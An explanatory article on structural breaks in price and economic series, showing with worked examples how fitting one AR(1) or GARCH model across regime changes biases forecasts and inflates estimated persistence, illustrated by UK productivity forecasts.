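# Structural breaks in price series: why one model fitted across a regime change forecasts poorly, and what forecasters do about it

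## What a structural break is and how forecasts are judged

A time series is a list of observations in date order, such as a share's closing price on each trading day. Forecasters usually treat a series as the output of a process with fixed numbers, called parameters, such as the average rate of growth or the typical size of daily movements. A structural break is a lasting change in those parameters at some date. A regime is a period in which the parameters stay the same.

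Structural breaks make forecasting harder because forecasters estimate a model's parameters from past data. The usual method, least squares, chooses the parameter values that minimize the sum of squared errors over the whole sample. If the sample contains a break, the estimates match neither regime. The textbook chapter *Nonstationarity II* describes the result as an average relationship that can mislead badly and forecast poorly.

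### Prices, returns and some simple models

Analysts usually model returns rather than prices, because a ten-dollar move is 50% of the price of a 20-dollar share but only 0.5% of the price of a 2,000-dollar share. They most often use the log return, which is the natural logarithm of today's price minus that of yesterday's. A rise from 100 to 105 is a log return of 4.88%, and the fall back to 100 is −4.88%. These sum to zero, matching the unchanged price, whereas the ordinary percentage changes (5% and −4.76%) do not.

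The simplest model of returns is the constant-mean model, rₜ = μ + eₜ, where each return is a fixed average μ plus an unpredictable shock eₜ. The natural forecast of next month's return is the average of past returns. Under this model, the log price pₜ follows a random walk with drift μ, pₜ = pₜ₋₁ + μ + eₜ. With no drift (μ = 0), the best forecast of next month's price is this month's. This forecast is hard to beat, and exchange-rate researchers commonly use it as their benchmark, as Rossi (2021) notes in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*.

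Other series hover around a level, for example the ratio of dividends to share prices. The simplest model for them is the first-order autoregression, or AR(1):

yₜ = c + φyₜ₋₁ + eₜ

Each value is the sum of an intercept c, φ times the previous value, and a shock. If φ lies between −1 and 1, the series has a long-run mean m. When the series is at m and there is no shock, the next value is also m, so m = c + φm, which gives m = c/(1 − φ). With c = 1 and φ = 0.5, the mean is 2.

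The slope φ also sets the persistence of the series, meaning how slowly the effect of a shock fades. At φ = 0.5, half the effect has gone after one period, while at φ = 0.9 that takes between six and seven periods. At φ = 1 the effect never fades, the formula for the mean divides by zero, and the series is a random walk. Raising φ from 0.5 to 0.75 with the intercept unchanged doubles the long-run mean from 2 to 4. A change in dynamics is therefore usually also a location shift, a change in the average level around which the series moves.

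Volatility is the standard deviation of returns. In financial data it alternates between calm and turbulent periods, which alone does not indicate a structural break, because GARCH models, in which today's variance depends on yesterday's shock and yesterday's variance, produce such periods with parameters that never change. Banks and funds use volatility to estimate Value-at-Risk (VaR), the loss that a position should exceed only with a stated small probability. If daily returns follow a normal distribution with mean zero and volatility of 1%, the one-day VaR at the 1% level is 2.33% of the position, or about $23,300 on $1 million.

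### Breaks, outliers, drift and recurring regimes

Casini and Perron (2018), in *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, give the standard formal set-up. A series with m breaks has m + 1 regimes, and in regime j it follows

yₜ = xₜ′β + zₜ′δⱼ + uₜ

Here x and z are explanatory variables and u is the error. The coefficients β stay the same throughout, while the coefficients δ take a new value in each regime. Casini and Perron call the change pure if every coefficient changes and partial if only some do. In the constant-mean model with one break, the average return is μ₁ up to the break date and μ₂ after it. The forecaster does not know the two averages or the break date.

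An outlier is a single odd observation, after which the old process continues. Whether an event counts as an outlier depends on the series. Suppose a share drops 10% in a day on bad news and its returns then behave as before. The drop is an outlier in the returns but a permanent step down in the price, because a random walk does not tend to reverse past shocks. A break in the average return would appear in the log price as a change of slope.

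In drift, the parameters move a little every period, so the change has no single date. Usage varies, and *Nonstationarity II* counts gradual changes as breaks too. The two also overlap, since a long run of tiny breaks is drift. British productivity after the financial crisis of 2007–09 is hard to classify as one or the other. In the Economics Observatory's *Why can economic forecasts go wrong?*, the economists Jennifer Castle and David Hendry describe how the Office for Budget Responsibility, the UK's official forecaster, went on projecting the pre-2008 growth trend long after it had stopped. The plotted series shows an obvious shift around 2011 in hindsight, but this was unclear at the time.

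Finally, breaks differ in whether the old regime can return. Ang and Timmermann (2011), in *Regime Changes and Financial Markets*, separate regimes that recur, such as recessions and expansions or calm and turbulent markets, from unique ones that the series never revisits. They suggest that the second kind suits technological change and laws that are unlikely to be reversed. If regimes recur, data from the last turbulent spell can help forecast the next one, but after a unique break the old data may not help at all.

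One terrible month could be an outlier, the first month of a new regime or the return of an old one. These cases can look identical at the forecast origin, the date when the forecast is made, and forecasters can tell which it is only from later months' data.

### What can change in a price series

Smith, using a model that allows for breaks, estimates that the US equity premium, the extra return investors expect from shares over a safe asset, fell from 8.16% in 1951 to 1.15% in 1985. About half of the fall was an unusually high premium returning to its long-run mean, as happens in an autoregression within a single regime. The rest was a decline in the expected return on shares, which Smith ties largely to the Federal Reserve's 1951 accord with the Treasury and its "monetarist policy experiment" of 1979–82. Such estimates are imprecise. If yearly returns have a volatility of 16%, even a thirty-year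 average has a standard error of about three percentage points.

A break can change the dynamics of a series, meaning how its values depend on earlier ones. From 1979 through 1982 the Federal Reserve steered by the quantity of money, and Ang and Timmermann report that interest rates behaved markedly differently in those years. Their basic regime model is an AR(1), which predicts each value from the one before, and its intercept, slope and volatility can all differ between regimes. *Break Risk* (Smith and Timmermann, 2020) reports changes in the slope for the dividend-price ratio of US industries. Across the regimes it identifies between the 1920s and 2015, the coefficient on last month's ratio ranges from 0.70 to 0.90. Taken alone, a coefficient of 0.70 halves the effect of a shock in about two months, while a coefficient of 0.90 takes about six and a half months.

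A structural break can change the link between a price and its predictor. The theory of uncovered interest parity holds that the gap between two countries' interest rates should predict the movement of their exchange rate. Rossi plots monthly forecasts of the pound against the dollar on this basis. They track the swings somewhat better than a random walk does until the end of 1990, and worse afterwards. Rossi also warns that a researcher who tries enough predictors will find some that worked by luck, and that their later failure looks just like a break.

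Smith and Timmermann used the dividend-price ratio to predict the returns of individual US stocks and found eight breaks in this relationship in ninety years of monthly data, roughly one a decade. The count partly reflects their initial assumption of a break about every ten years. When they assumed one every twenty years instead, they found five.

A structural break can change a series' volatility. Ang and Timmermann note that the average, volatility and correlations of stock returns all changed dramatically at the start of the 2008–09 global financial crisis and stayed changed throughout it. Breaks often affect several properties at once. A cleaner example comes from outside the markets. Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, fits a forecasting model to US output and finds that the variance of its errors fell from 14.8 to 4.9 after 1983.

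Hansen observes that a break in variance need not affect the central forecast, but it does make any forecast of the range of likely outcomes unreliable. In the VaR example above, if daily volatility doubles from 1% to 2% and the bank keeps quoting a limit of 2.33%, losses exceed the limit on about one day in eight instead of the intended one in a hundred.

### Why the parameters change

Breaks can occur when a central bank changes its methods, or when a technology or law permanently changes the economy. They can also come from within markets, as when investors' appetite for risk shifts. Smith and Timmermann point out that a predictable pattern in returns should disappear once investors try to profit from it.

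Policy changes also alter the coefficients of fitted models, as the economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 in what is now called the Lucas critique. Rossi quotes its conclusion that "any change in policy will systematically alter the structure of econometric models." A fitted equation describes how people behaved over some period. Their behaviour depended on their expectations, which depended on the policy then in force. When the policy changes, people revise their behaviour, and the coefficients change as a result.

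Suppose an economist fits an equation for the effect of a tax credit on business investment, using data from years in which firms believed each credit would be permanent. The government then offers a credit that will last one year. Firms bring forward projects to claim it, and investment rises by far more than the equation predicted. The economist fitted the equation correctly, and it may have forecast well until the announcement.

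The UK's pandemic furlough scheme similarly disrupted a dependable relationship between output and unemployment. A large fall in output normally brings heavy job losses. In 2020 output fell by more than in any other year on record, but unemployment rose far less than past experience implied because the government was protecting jobs.

The critique explains only some forecast failures. The pandemic itself and the rise in energy prices after Russia's invasion of Ukraine also upset forecasts, and neither was a change in policy rules.

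### Judging a forecast

The forecast error is the outcome minus the forecast. The most common measure of accuracy is the mean squared forecast error (MSFE), the average of the squared errors. Its square root, the RMSFE, is in the same units as the data. Squaring gives large errors much more weight than small ones. In November 2021 the Bank of England forecast inflation of 3.4% for the end of 2022, and the outcome was 9.2%. That error of 5.8 percentage points adds as much to the sum of squared errors as about 34 errors of one point each.

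The MSFE has three parts:

MSFE = squared bias + estimation error + noise

Bias is the amount by which the forecast is wrong on average. Estimation error comes from working out the parameters from a limited sample. Noise is the part of the outcome that nobody could forecast, even with the true parameters.

Suppose monthly returns have a volatility of 4%, and a forecaster predicts next month's return with the average of the last 60 months, all from one regime. Noise contributes 4² = 16 to the MSFE. The 60-month average varies around the true mean with a variance of 16/60, or about 0.27, and the bias is zero, so the MSFE is about 16.27. If the forecast were half a percentage point too high on average, the bias would add 0.5² = 0.25 and raise the MSFE by about 1.5%. That bias is about six percentage points a year, which is large for an investor, but it changes the MSFE little because nearly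 all of the MSFE comes from noise in returns.

Near a break, including data from before it can add bias to a forecast but reduce the variance of the forecast error, because the model is fitted to more observations. *Small Sample Properties of Forecasts from Autoregressive Models under Structural Breaks* examines this trade-off in detail.

Forecasts are judged on data the forecaster has not yet seen. Fitting past data is much easier, because anyone can improve the fit by adding parameters, some of which will describe accidents of the sample. To imitate real forecasting, researchers estimate the model on data up to some date, predict the next value, record the error, move the date forward and repeat. Rossi calls this a pseudo out-of-sample exercise.

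A genuine out-of-sample record does not protect against a break that has yet to happen. Castle and Hendry fitted an AR(1) to monthly UK output for 2017–2019 and used it to forecast 2020. Models of this kind usually do reasonably well in forecasting competitions, but the 2020 outcomes fell far outside a band meant to contain 95% of them. In their Economics Observatory article, they do not blame the model, since forecasters can do little about a large shift that comes after the forecast. They reserve "bad" for forecasts that are still poor once the shift has shown up in the data.

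Structural breaks and changes in forecast error do not always occur together, either. Rossi gives a simple case in which a predictor x with coefficient β drives the series, but a forecaster who doesn't know this always forecasts zero. The expected squared error is then the variance of the noise plus β² times the variance of x. If the noise variance is 3, β is 1 and the variance of x is 1, the error is 4. If β doubles while the variance of x falls to a quarter, the error is still 4, so the break does not show up in the forecasting record. If β stays at 1 and the variance of x rises to 4, the error rises to 7 without any break in the coefficient. An exact offset like the first would be a coincidence, but the second case is much more likely in practice because the predictors in financial models also have volatile and calm periods.

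## How fitting across a break biases the forecast

Suppose a share's daily return averages +0.2% for 150 days and −0.1% for the next 50, with a volatility of 1% throughout. On day 200 a forecaster who does not know about the break fits the constant-mean model to the whole sample. Leaving sampling error aside, the estimate is

(150 × 0.2 − 50 × 0.1) / 200 = 0.125

The forecast for day 201 is a gain of 0.125%, but the share now loses 0.1% on an average day. The forecast has the wrong sign and is 0.225 percentage points too high.

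The bias hardly matters for a single day's forecast. The squared bias is 0.05 and the noise contributes 1, so the bias raises the MSFE by about 5%. The return falls short of the forecast on 59% of days instead of 50%, and the forecaster would need months of results to tell that from chance.

Over 30 days the daily bias adds up to 6.75 points, while the noise grows only to √30 × 1%, or about 5.5%, because good and bad days partly cancel. The forecaster expects a gain of 3.75%, but the average outcome is a loss of 3%, and the return falls short of the forecast in about 89% of 30-day periods. The pooled forecast also understates the risk of large losses. Its 95% band runs from −7.0% to +14.5%, and the share should end below that band 2.5% of the time but does so about 23% of the time.

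In general, if a share w of the sample comes from before the break, the pooled estimate is a weighted average of the two regimes' means:

pooled mean = wμ₁ + (1 − w)μ₂

A mean fitted across the break differs from the new regime's mean by w(μ₁ − μ₂), where w is the share of the sample from before the break and μ₁ and μ₂ are the mean daily returns before and after it. In this example, the bias is 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.225 per day. Over h days, the bias is h times as large and the noise is √h times as large, so the two are equal when h = (daily volatility / daily bias)². Here that is (1/0.225)², or about 20 days.

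With an expanding window, the bias shrinks slowly as new data arrive. The pooled mean stays above zero until the new regime has lasted 300 days, twice as long as the old one, and even then it is 0.1 points too high. Using only the data since the break would remove the bias, but an average of 50 noisy returns is imprecise, so this does not always improve the forecast.

The model's overall fit gives little sign of the bias. Its errors average +0.075 points over the first 150 days and −0.225 over the last 50, so they sum to zero over the full 200 days. Their standard deviation is 1.008%, almost the same as the true volatility.

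### Sources of error in an autoregression

The constant-mean model has only one parameter that can go wrong in this way. An autoregression has two, the long-run mean and the slope, and changes in them have very different effects. In the 1990s the econometricians Michael Clements and David Hendry drew up a taxonomy of every source of error in such a forecast. Hendry (2008), in *The Econometrics of Macroeconomic Forecasting*, sets it out for a system of several series, but the same terms apply to a single AR(1).

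It helps to rewrite the AR(1) in terms of distance from the long-run mean m:

yₜ − m = φ(yₜ₋₁ − m) + eₜ

If the latest value is y₀, the forecast for h periods ahead is m + φʰ(y₀ − m). With m = 2, φ = 0.5 and a latest value of 6, the forecasts are 4, 3, 2.5 and so on, approaching 2.

Now suppose that just after the forecast origin the mean changes from m₁ to m₂ and the slope from φ₁ to φ₂. The forecaster is using estimates m̂ and φ̂ from the old data. Write m̄ and φ̄ for the values those estimates would take on average over many samples. The forecast error is then approximately the sum of eight terms:

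| Source of error | Term | Zero on average? |
|---|---|---|
| Change in slope | (φ₂ʰ − φ₁ʰ)(y₀ − m₁) | Yes |
| Shift in long-run mean | (1 − φ₂ʰ)(m₂ − m₁) | No |
| Misspecified slope | (φ₁ʰ − φ̄ʰ)(y₀ − m₁) | Yes |
| Misspecified mean | (1 − φ̄ʰ)(m₁ − m̄) | No |
| Estimation of slope | (φ̄ʰ − φ̂ʰ)(y₀ − m₁) | Nearly |
| Estimation of mean | (1 − φ̄ʰ)(m̄ − m̂) | Nearly |
| Mismeasured latest value | φ̄ʰ × (true y₀ − measured y₀) | Usually |
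| Future shocks | eₕ + φ₂eₕ₋₁ + … + φ₂ʰ⁻¹e₁ | Yes |

**Shift in the long-run mean.** If the intercept rises from 1 to 2 and the slope stays at 0.5, the mean moves from 2 to 4. If the latest value is 2, the old model forecasts 2 for every future period. The outcomes average 3 one period ahead, 3.5 two periods ahead and 3.75 three periods ahead, so the forecast is too low by 1, then 1.5, then 1.75. The error approaches 2, the full size of the shift, and Hendry stresses that it does not fade at longer horizons.

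**Change in slope.** If the slope rises from 0.5 to 0.75 and the intercept falls from 1 to 0.5, the mean stays at 2. When the latest value is 3, the old model forecasts 2.5 but the outcome averages 2.75, an average error of +0.25. When the latest value is 1, the old model forecasts 1.5 but the outcome averages 1.25, an average error of −0.25. When the latest value is 2, the average error is zero.

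**Misspecification.** The model is wrong about the old regime even before the break. A wrong slope adds an error proportional to the distance from the mean, as a change in slope does. A wrong mean is rare if the old data come from a single regime, because almost all estimation methods make the errors within the sample average zero. This protection fails if the sample contains a break that the forecaster has missed. In the return series, the slope is zero, so both mean terms count in full. The shift contributes −0.3, and the gap between the old mean and the pooled mean contributes 0.2 − 0.125 = +0.075. The total, −0.225, is the bias calculated above with the sign reversed, because the forecast error is the outcome minus the forecast.

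Leaving out a relevant variable has a similar effect, as Clements and Hendry (2010) point out in *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts*. If steady buying by an index fund adds 0.1 points to a share's average daily return, a model that omits the fund is not biased, because its estimated mean already includes the 0.1. When the fund stops buying, the model's forecasts become 0.1 points too high every day.

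Estimation error usually adds little to forecast error. For a stable AR(1) with T observations, *Small Sample Properties of Forecasts from Autoregressive Models under Structural Breaks* gives the one-step mean squared forecast error as approximately the noise variance times (1 + 2/T). With 200 observations, estimation adds about 1%.

The latest value of economic output, unlike a closing share price, is not known exactly when it is first estimated. Statistical offices fill in figures for firms that have not yet reported, and the Economics Observatory article notes that the rules for doing so ignore a shift that has just happened. The errors can therefore all be in the same direction just after a break, when accurate figures matter most.

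The new slope, φ, determines how future shocks (the noise) build up, so a rise in φ makes longer forecasts less certain even if the mean stays the same.

### Why shifts in the mean cause systematic errors

A shift in the mean, m₂ − m₁, causes a systematic error because it is a fixed number with the same sign at every forecast origin, so it does not cancel over many forecasts. Errors from the slope terms usually do cancel, because each term multiplies the distance between the latest value and the long-run mean, and a stable series is above its mean about as often as below it.

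Least squares gives biased slope estimates in small samples, but this need not bias the forecast. Hendry explains why, using a process with no intercept. If the shocks have a symmetric distribution, any sequence of shocks is as likely as the same sequence with every sign reversed. Both sequences give the same slope estimate, but their latest values are equally far from the mean on opposite sides, so the forecast errors are equal and opposite. *Small Sample Properties* extends a related result, for models with an intercept, to cases where the slope has changed during the sample.

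A changed slope still makes forecasts less accurate. In the example above, with a noise variance of 1, it raises the one-step MSFE at the time of the break by about 8%. Two periods ahead, the accumulated shocks have a variance of 1.56, but the old model implies 1.25, so its range of likely outcomes is too narrow. The part of the error that comes from y₀ − m₁ shrinks toward zero at longer horizons.

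Errors from a wrong slope cancel only on average. A persistent series can stay above its mean for a long time, and the errors then keep the same sign. A short run of misses in one direction is therefore weak evidence of a location shift.

A change in slope usually moves the mean as well. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2024), in *Improving models and forecasts after equilibrium-mean shifts*, call this an induced shift, as opposed to a direct shift, in which only the intercept changes. One example is the rise in φ from 0.5 to 0.75 that moved the mean from 2 to 4. The exception is a series with a zero intercept, whose mean is zero whatever the slope. Daily returns are close to this case, but the ratio of dividends to prices is not.

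Induced shifts still affect forecasts after the break because the series moves gradually to its new mean. Four periods after the slope changes from 0.5 to 0.75, the series averages only 3.37, compared with a new mean of 4. Castle and colleagues add a term to the taxonomy for this gap between the latest value and the new mean. The term matters most soon after the break, and it disappears if the model has the right slope.

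### Breaks before and after the forecast origin

The taxonomy doesn't show whether the forecaster could have done anything about a shift. That depends on when the shift happened. In *Forecasting with Breaks*, Clements and Hendry (2006) treat breaks that happen after the forecast separately from those already in the sample.

On day 150, the last day of the old regime, the best estimate of the average daily return is +0.2%. The forecaster therefore expects a gain of 6% over the next 30 days, but the new regime brings an average loss of 3%. This error of 9 points is larger than the error from the pooled fit on day 200, but the forecaster could not have avoided it. All 150 observations come from the old regime, so a different window or weighting would give the same answer. By day 200 the sample includes 50 days from the new regime, which a better method could use.

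Hendry and Mizon (1999), in *On Selecting Policy Analysis Models by Forecast Accuracy*, argue that some forecasting methods adapt quickly to a break that has already happened, but none protects against an unanticipated break that comes later.

The AR(1) whose mean moves from 2 to 4 shows the difference. Compare the old model with a random walk forecast, which simply repeats the latest value, and ignore the shocks:

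| Forecast made | Latest value | Average outcome next period | Old AR(1) forecast | Random walk forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just before the break | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| One period after | 3 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Two periods after | 3.5 | 3.75 | 2.75 | 3.5 |
| Long after | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Both forecasts made just before the break are too low by 1. After that, the random walk's error halves each period, while the AR(1) forecast remains too low by 1 for as long as the forecaster keeps the old parameters. The series moves around 4 after the break, and every forecast from the old model starts there and falls back towards 2. A chart of these forecasts shows a row of lines pointing the same way, which Castle and Hendry call a hedgehog graph.

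The random walk loses its advantage when there is no break. Its MSFE is then a third higher than the AR(1)'s in this example, because it treats every temporary shock as permanent. Forecasters can also keep the old model and add its latest error to the next forecast, which is called an intercept correction.

Using data from after the break can also go wrong if the forecaster misjudges the kind of break. Castle and colleagues fitted an AR(1) to monthly UK output for 2019 and 2020, which included the first Covid lockdowns, and then forecast each month from January 2021 to June 2022. The model fitted the lockdown period very badly but forecast well. When they added terms for three one-month blips and four lasting changes of level, the model fitted closely but forecast far worse than the plain AR(1). They argue that one likely reason is that the added terms let the level change but not the slope.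 Letting the slope change at the same dates can improve forecasts markedly after an induced shift. They acknowledge that bad luck and overfitting could also have contributed.

The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) draws a similar distinction when it reviews its own forecasts. It separates errors caused by later shocks and policy changes, which it regards as inevitable, from those that better models, data or assumptions could have avoided. For example, the OBR's *Forecast evaluation report* (2026) describes how conflict in the Middle East pushed up energy prices after the OBR had finalised its March 2026 forecast, a few days before publication. Refitting the model to the data available in early March could not have helped.

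### A run of errors in British productivity forecasts

The OBR's forecasts of productivity, or output per hour worked, are a well-documented case of the avoidable kind. According to the OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2025), productivity grew by an average of 2.1% a year from 1998 to 2007, 0.6% from 2010 to 2019 and 0.4% from 2020 to 2024. This is a location shift in the growth rate but a change of trend in the level of productivity, so errors in the level accumulate as they do in the 30-day return forecast. If a forecaster expects growth of 2.1% a year and it turns out to be 0.6%, the forecast is 1.5 percentage points too high after one year and about 7.5 points too high after five.

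The OBR forecasts productivity up to five years ahead, twice a year. Castle, Hendry and Martinez (2026) show in *Improving Forecasting Accuracy at the OBR* that these forecasts have been persistently well above the outcomes since 2010. They explain the errors with a simple autoregression, which keeps forecasting a rise back to the old mean after the mean has fallen. This is the same error as in the table above, in the opposite direction. The OBR's actual model is a large system of equations, to which its staff add their own judgement, so the autoregression describes the pattern of the errors but not their precise cause.

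In the Economics Observatory comparison, which sets productivity in early 2009 to 100, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) forecasts have a root mean squared forecast error (RMSFE) of 3.63. A method that replaces the old trend with an estimate from recent data has an RMSFE of 1.21, a third as large. Castle and colleagues use the same kind of method, averaging over the previous two years. On data up to early 2020, it does substantially better than the OBR from about five quarters ahead. When they extend the comparison to 2025, the two perform similarly up to about ten quarters ahead, and the gap then widens with the horizon, as it would if the growth rate were biased.

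Castle and colleagues devised the method that performs best in this comparison. The forecasts also overlap, so twenty misses covering the same weak years are not independent. But other economists give the same diagnosis. *The Missing Link*, published by the National Institute of Economic and Social Research, attributes the errors largely to an expectation that growth would return to its mean. It adds that most other forecasters were also too optimistic.

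One of the OBR's assumptions closely resembles a pooled fit. Until November 2025 it assumed that growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labour and capital do not explain, would return to halfway between its averages before and after the financial crisis. This weights the two regimes equally. For output per hour, the midpoint of 2.1% and 0.6% is 1.35%, and the OBR's medium-term forecast was 1.3%. The assumption makes sense if the slowdown was partly temporary, but if it was a lasting break, the forecast was too high by half the difference between the regimes.

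The OBR cut its forecast for medium-term productivity growth by 0.5 points in November 2017 and by another 0.3 points, to 1.0%, in November 2025. Its forecasts were still too high between those cuts. City AM's *Productivity growth twitchy in wake-up call for OBR and Reeves* reports that output per hour in 2024 was 1.3% below what the OBR had forecast after that autumn's Budget, because the workforce had grown more than expected.

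Even the new figure of 1.0% is above the average of either period since 2010. The OBR argues that the effects of past shocks are fading and that artificial intelligence will add about 0.2 points to annual growth within five years. In its pessimistic scenario, growth stays at about 0.5%.

Financial forecasts can fail in the same way. Martinez, Castle and Hendry (2022), in *Smooth robust multi-horizon forecasts*, found persistent failure in forecasts of both ten-year US Treasury yields and UK productivity. They greatly reduced it in both cases by basing the long-run level on recent data.

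## Why a mixed sample makes shocks look too lasting

A missed shift in the mean also pushes the estimated slope of an autoregression towards one. The effects of shocks then appear to last much longer than they do within any single regime.

### Clusters on the 45-degree line

A scatter plot of each value against the one before it shows why. While an AR(1) with intercept 1 and slope 0.5 stays in one regime, the points form a cloud centred on (2, 2), and the best-fitting line has a slope of 0.5. If the intercept rises to 2, the mean rises to 4 and the later points form a second cloud centred on (4, 4). Both centres lie on the 45-degree line because the current and previous values have the same mean within a regime. Least squares fits a single line to both clouds. The farther apart the clouds are, the closer this line comes to passing through both centres, and the closer its slope gets to one.

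*Neglecting Parameter Changes in Autoregressive Models* (Hillebrand, 2004) uses this picture to explain the problem. The number of breaks and the parameter that changed do not matter, as long as the mean moved. If the slope changes but the mean stays the same, the clouds share a centre and the pooled slope lies between the two true slopes.

How far the slope rises depends on the size of the shift. If every regime has the same slope φ, the pooled slope in a long sample is approximately

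pooled slope = φ + (1 − φ) × B / (B + s²)

s² is the variance of the series within a regime, and B is the variance of the regime means around the overall mean, weighted by regime length. If φ is 0.5, shocks have a variance of 1 (so s² is 1.33), and the mean moves from 2 to 4 between two regimes of equal length, then B is 1 and the pooled slope is 0.71. If the mean moves from 2 to 6 instead, B is 4 and the pooled slope is 0.875. At that slope, half the effect of a shock seems to take about five periods to fade, when it really takes one.

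Hillebrand states that the estimate converges to one when the regimes are long and their means are sufficiently distinct. The second condition matters because, for a shift of a given size, the formula gives a slope below one however long the regimes last.

Average returns usually shift too little to cause noticeable false persistence. The share whose average daily return fell from +0.2% to −0.1% had a volatility of 1%, so B is about 0.017 and s² is 1, and the pooled slope is 0.017 instead of zero. False persistence is a problem for series whose level moves by more than their usual spread, such as some interest rates and, above all, volatility.

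As Hillebrand recounts, the econometrician Pierre Perron showed in 1989 that the estimated slope tends to one when a series contains a shift in its level or trend. His result concerned the Dickey–Fuller test, which economists use to check whether a series is a random walk by testing whether its slope could be one. A series that returns quickly to its mean can therefore look like a random walk if that mean has shifted. Hendry and Neale found in 1991 that such tests wrongly indicate a random walk too often when there are breaks.

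### A slope of 0.3 that looks like 0.98

Hillebrand simulates 9,000 observations in three regimes of 3,000. In all three, each value carries over 0.3 of the previous value and 0.1 of the previous shock. Only the intercept changes, from 0.05 to 0.10 to 0.15. The estimated share carried over from the previous value is about 0.30 when each regime is fitted separately, but 0.98 when one model is fitted to the whole sample.

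The shocks have a standard deviation of 0.01. The regime means are 7.1, 14.3 and 21.4 times that size, so each shift is about seven times as large as a typical shock. The effect in this example is therefore close to its maximum.

Five periods after a shock, the true slope leaves 0.3⁵ of its effect, or 0.2%. The pooled slope implies 0.98⁵, or 90%. Suppose the series is in its last regime and a shock of +2 has just lifted it from 21.4 to 23.4. Ignoring the small carry-over from the previous shock, the forecasts for five periods ahead are:

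| Model | Mean | Slope | Forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to the last regime | 21.4 | 0.30 | 21.4 | 0 |
| Pooled fit | 14.3 | 0.98 | 22.6 | 1.1 too high |
| Pooled mean with the true slope | 14.3 | 0.30 | 14.3 | 7.1 too low |

The pooled forecast still includes 1.8 of the shock when almost nothing should remain. A slow pull towards the wrong mean lowers the forecast by 0.7, which leaves it 1.1 too high. Its range of likely outcomes is also more than twice as wide as it should be, because shocks from five periods accumulate in the model.

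The last row is much worse because correcting the slope without correcting the mean makes the forecast return quickly to an average of three regimes, a level the series has left. The inflated slope offsets most of the forecast error that the wrong mean would otherwise cause.

### Persistence in volatility

Volatility is where analysts most often meet slopes near one. Their standard model is GARCH(1,1), in which hₜ is the variance of today's return given everything up to yesterday:

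hₜ = ω + αε²ₜ₋₁ + βhₜ₋₁

Here ε is the return minus its average, ω is a constant, α sets how strongly variance reacts to yesterday's squared shock, and β sets how much of yesterday's variance carries over. The model's persistence is λ = α + β. If λ is below one, the variance has a long-run average H = ω/(1 − λ).

Forecasts more than one day ahead depend on λ alone. The squared shock on a future day is on average equal to that day's variance, so α and β multiply the same number, and the expected variance each day is ω + λ times that of the day before. The forecast for k days ahead is then

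H + λᵏ⁻¹(h₁ − H)

where h₁ is tomorrow's variance. This has the same form as the AR(1) forecast, with λ as the slope. At λ = 0.90, half of any gap between the variance and its long-run average closes in about 7 days. At λ = 0.99 that takes about 69 days.

Suppose a share's long-run volatility is 1% a day and, after a crash, the forecast for tomorrow is 3%. Twenty trading days later, the forecast is 1.4% if persistence is 0.90 and 2.7% if it is 0.99. For a $1 million position, the one-day VaR at the 1% level is then about $33,000 and $64,000 respectively. A bank that overestimates persistence will therefore hold far too much capital after most of the risk has passed.

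A change in ω alone moves the long-run variance, and the scatter plot of today's variance against yesterday's again has several clouds on the 45-degree line. Hillebrand (2003), in *Overlaying Time Scales and Persistence Estimation in GARCH(1,1) Models*, shows that one such change can be enough. If a regime's average variance is Hᵢ and the pooled average is H, then a pooled model that is right on average in that regime must satisfy

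Hᵢ − H = λ(Hᵢ − H)

and only λ = 1 does so. The derivation treats the variance as observable, whereas analysts have to infer it from returns. Simulations with breaks of a realistic size for shares gave the same result, with estimates close to one although the true variance returned to its mean within days. In practice the estimates stop a little short of one, since a fitted model can be somewhat wrong on average in each regime.

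The economist Francis Diebold had suggested this in 1986, commenting on a paper that proposed setting λ to exactly one. His example was interest rates, where shifts in monetary policy could change ω. Lamoureux and Lastrapes (1990), in *Persistence in Variance, Structural Change, and the GARCH Model*, tested the idea on daily stock returns by letting ω differ across successive periods of equal length. Both this analysis and a simulation confirmed that ignoring shifts in ω can make estimated persistence too high.

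Published estimates fit this explanation. Krämer and Tameze Azamo (2006), in *Structural Change and long memory in the GARCH(1,1)-model*, collected values of λ from studies of daily share and currency returns, and these rise with sample length. The estimate was 0.73 for a sample of 358 days and 0.83 for 750 days of the S&P 500 in the 1950s. For six currencies over 1,245 days it ranged from 0.94 to 0.99, and in samples longer than 2,000 days it was almost indistinguishable from one.

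The length of time covered seems to matter more than the number of observations. About 3,000 hourly returns, which cover only a few months, gave persistence estimates between 0.4 and 0.7, while about 500 monthly returns gave more than 0.9. One unchanging GARCH process would produce the opposite pattern, with lower persistence in monthly data than in hourly data. For example, a persistence of 0.99 per day is only 0.81 per month of 21 trading days (0.99^21). But four decades of monthly data are likely to contain many more breaks than a few months of hourly data.

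Mikosch and Stărică (2004), in *Changes of Structure in Financial Time Series and the GARCH Model*, examined S&P 500 returns from 1953 to 1990. A single GARCH(1,1) described the first ten years quite well but not the longer series, and the largest change came between 1973 and 1975, around the oil crisis. They also point out that λ = 1 would imply that returns have infinite variance, since H = ω/(1 − λ) is then not finite. Studies of extreme returns contradict this.

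### How much of the persistence is false

High volatility does last, so a pooled estimate of α + β near one reflects real persistence, but it wrongly implies that all of it comes from individual shocks. Klaassen (2002), in *Improving GARCH Volatility Forecasts with Regime-Switching GARCH*, distinguishes the persistence of volatile periods from the persistence of individual shocks. Suppose that returns have a constant high variance for a year and a constant low variance for the next. Volatility is then persistent, although no shock affects later variance. A single-regime GARCH model cannot represent the two periods, so all the persistence shows up in its estimate of α + β.

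Hillebrand finds both a slow and a fast time scale in the volatility of US share indices from 1985 to 2001. Over the whole period λ was 0.986 for the Dow Jones and 0.991 for the S&P 500, which imply half-lives of about 50 and 78 trading days. After removing this slow movement, Hillebrand searched the remainder for cycles and found a much shorter time scale of 5 to 10 days. The slow scale corresponds to changes between volatility regimes, and the fast one to the return towards the average within a regime.

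The same contrast appears in cryptocurrencies. *Do Cryptocurrency Markets Differentiate Infrastructure from Regulatory Shocks?* (2026) estimates GARCH models for six cryptocurrencies, then re-estimates them on the segments between detected breaks, many of which fall around the collapse of the FTX exchange in November 2022. Average persistence is 0.988 for the full samples and about 0.910 within segments, which correspond to half-lives of about 57 days and 7 days. Persistence falls less for Bitcoin, from 0.998 to 0.979, than for Ether, from 0.998 to 0.864.

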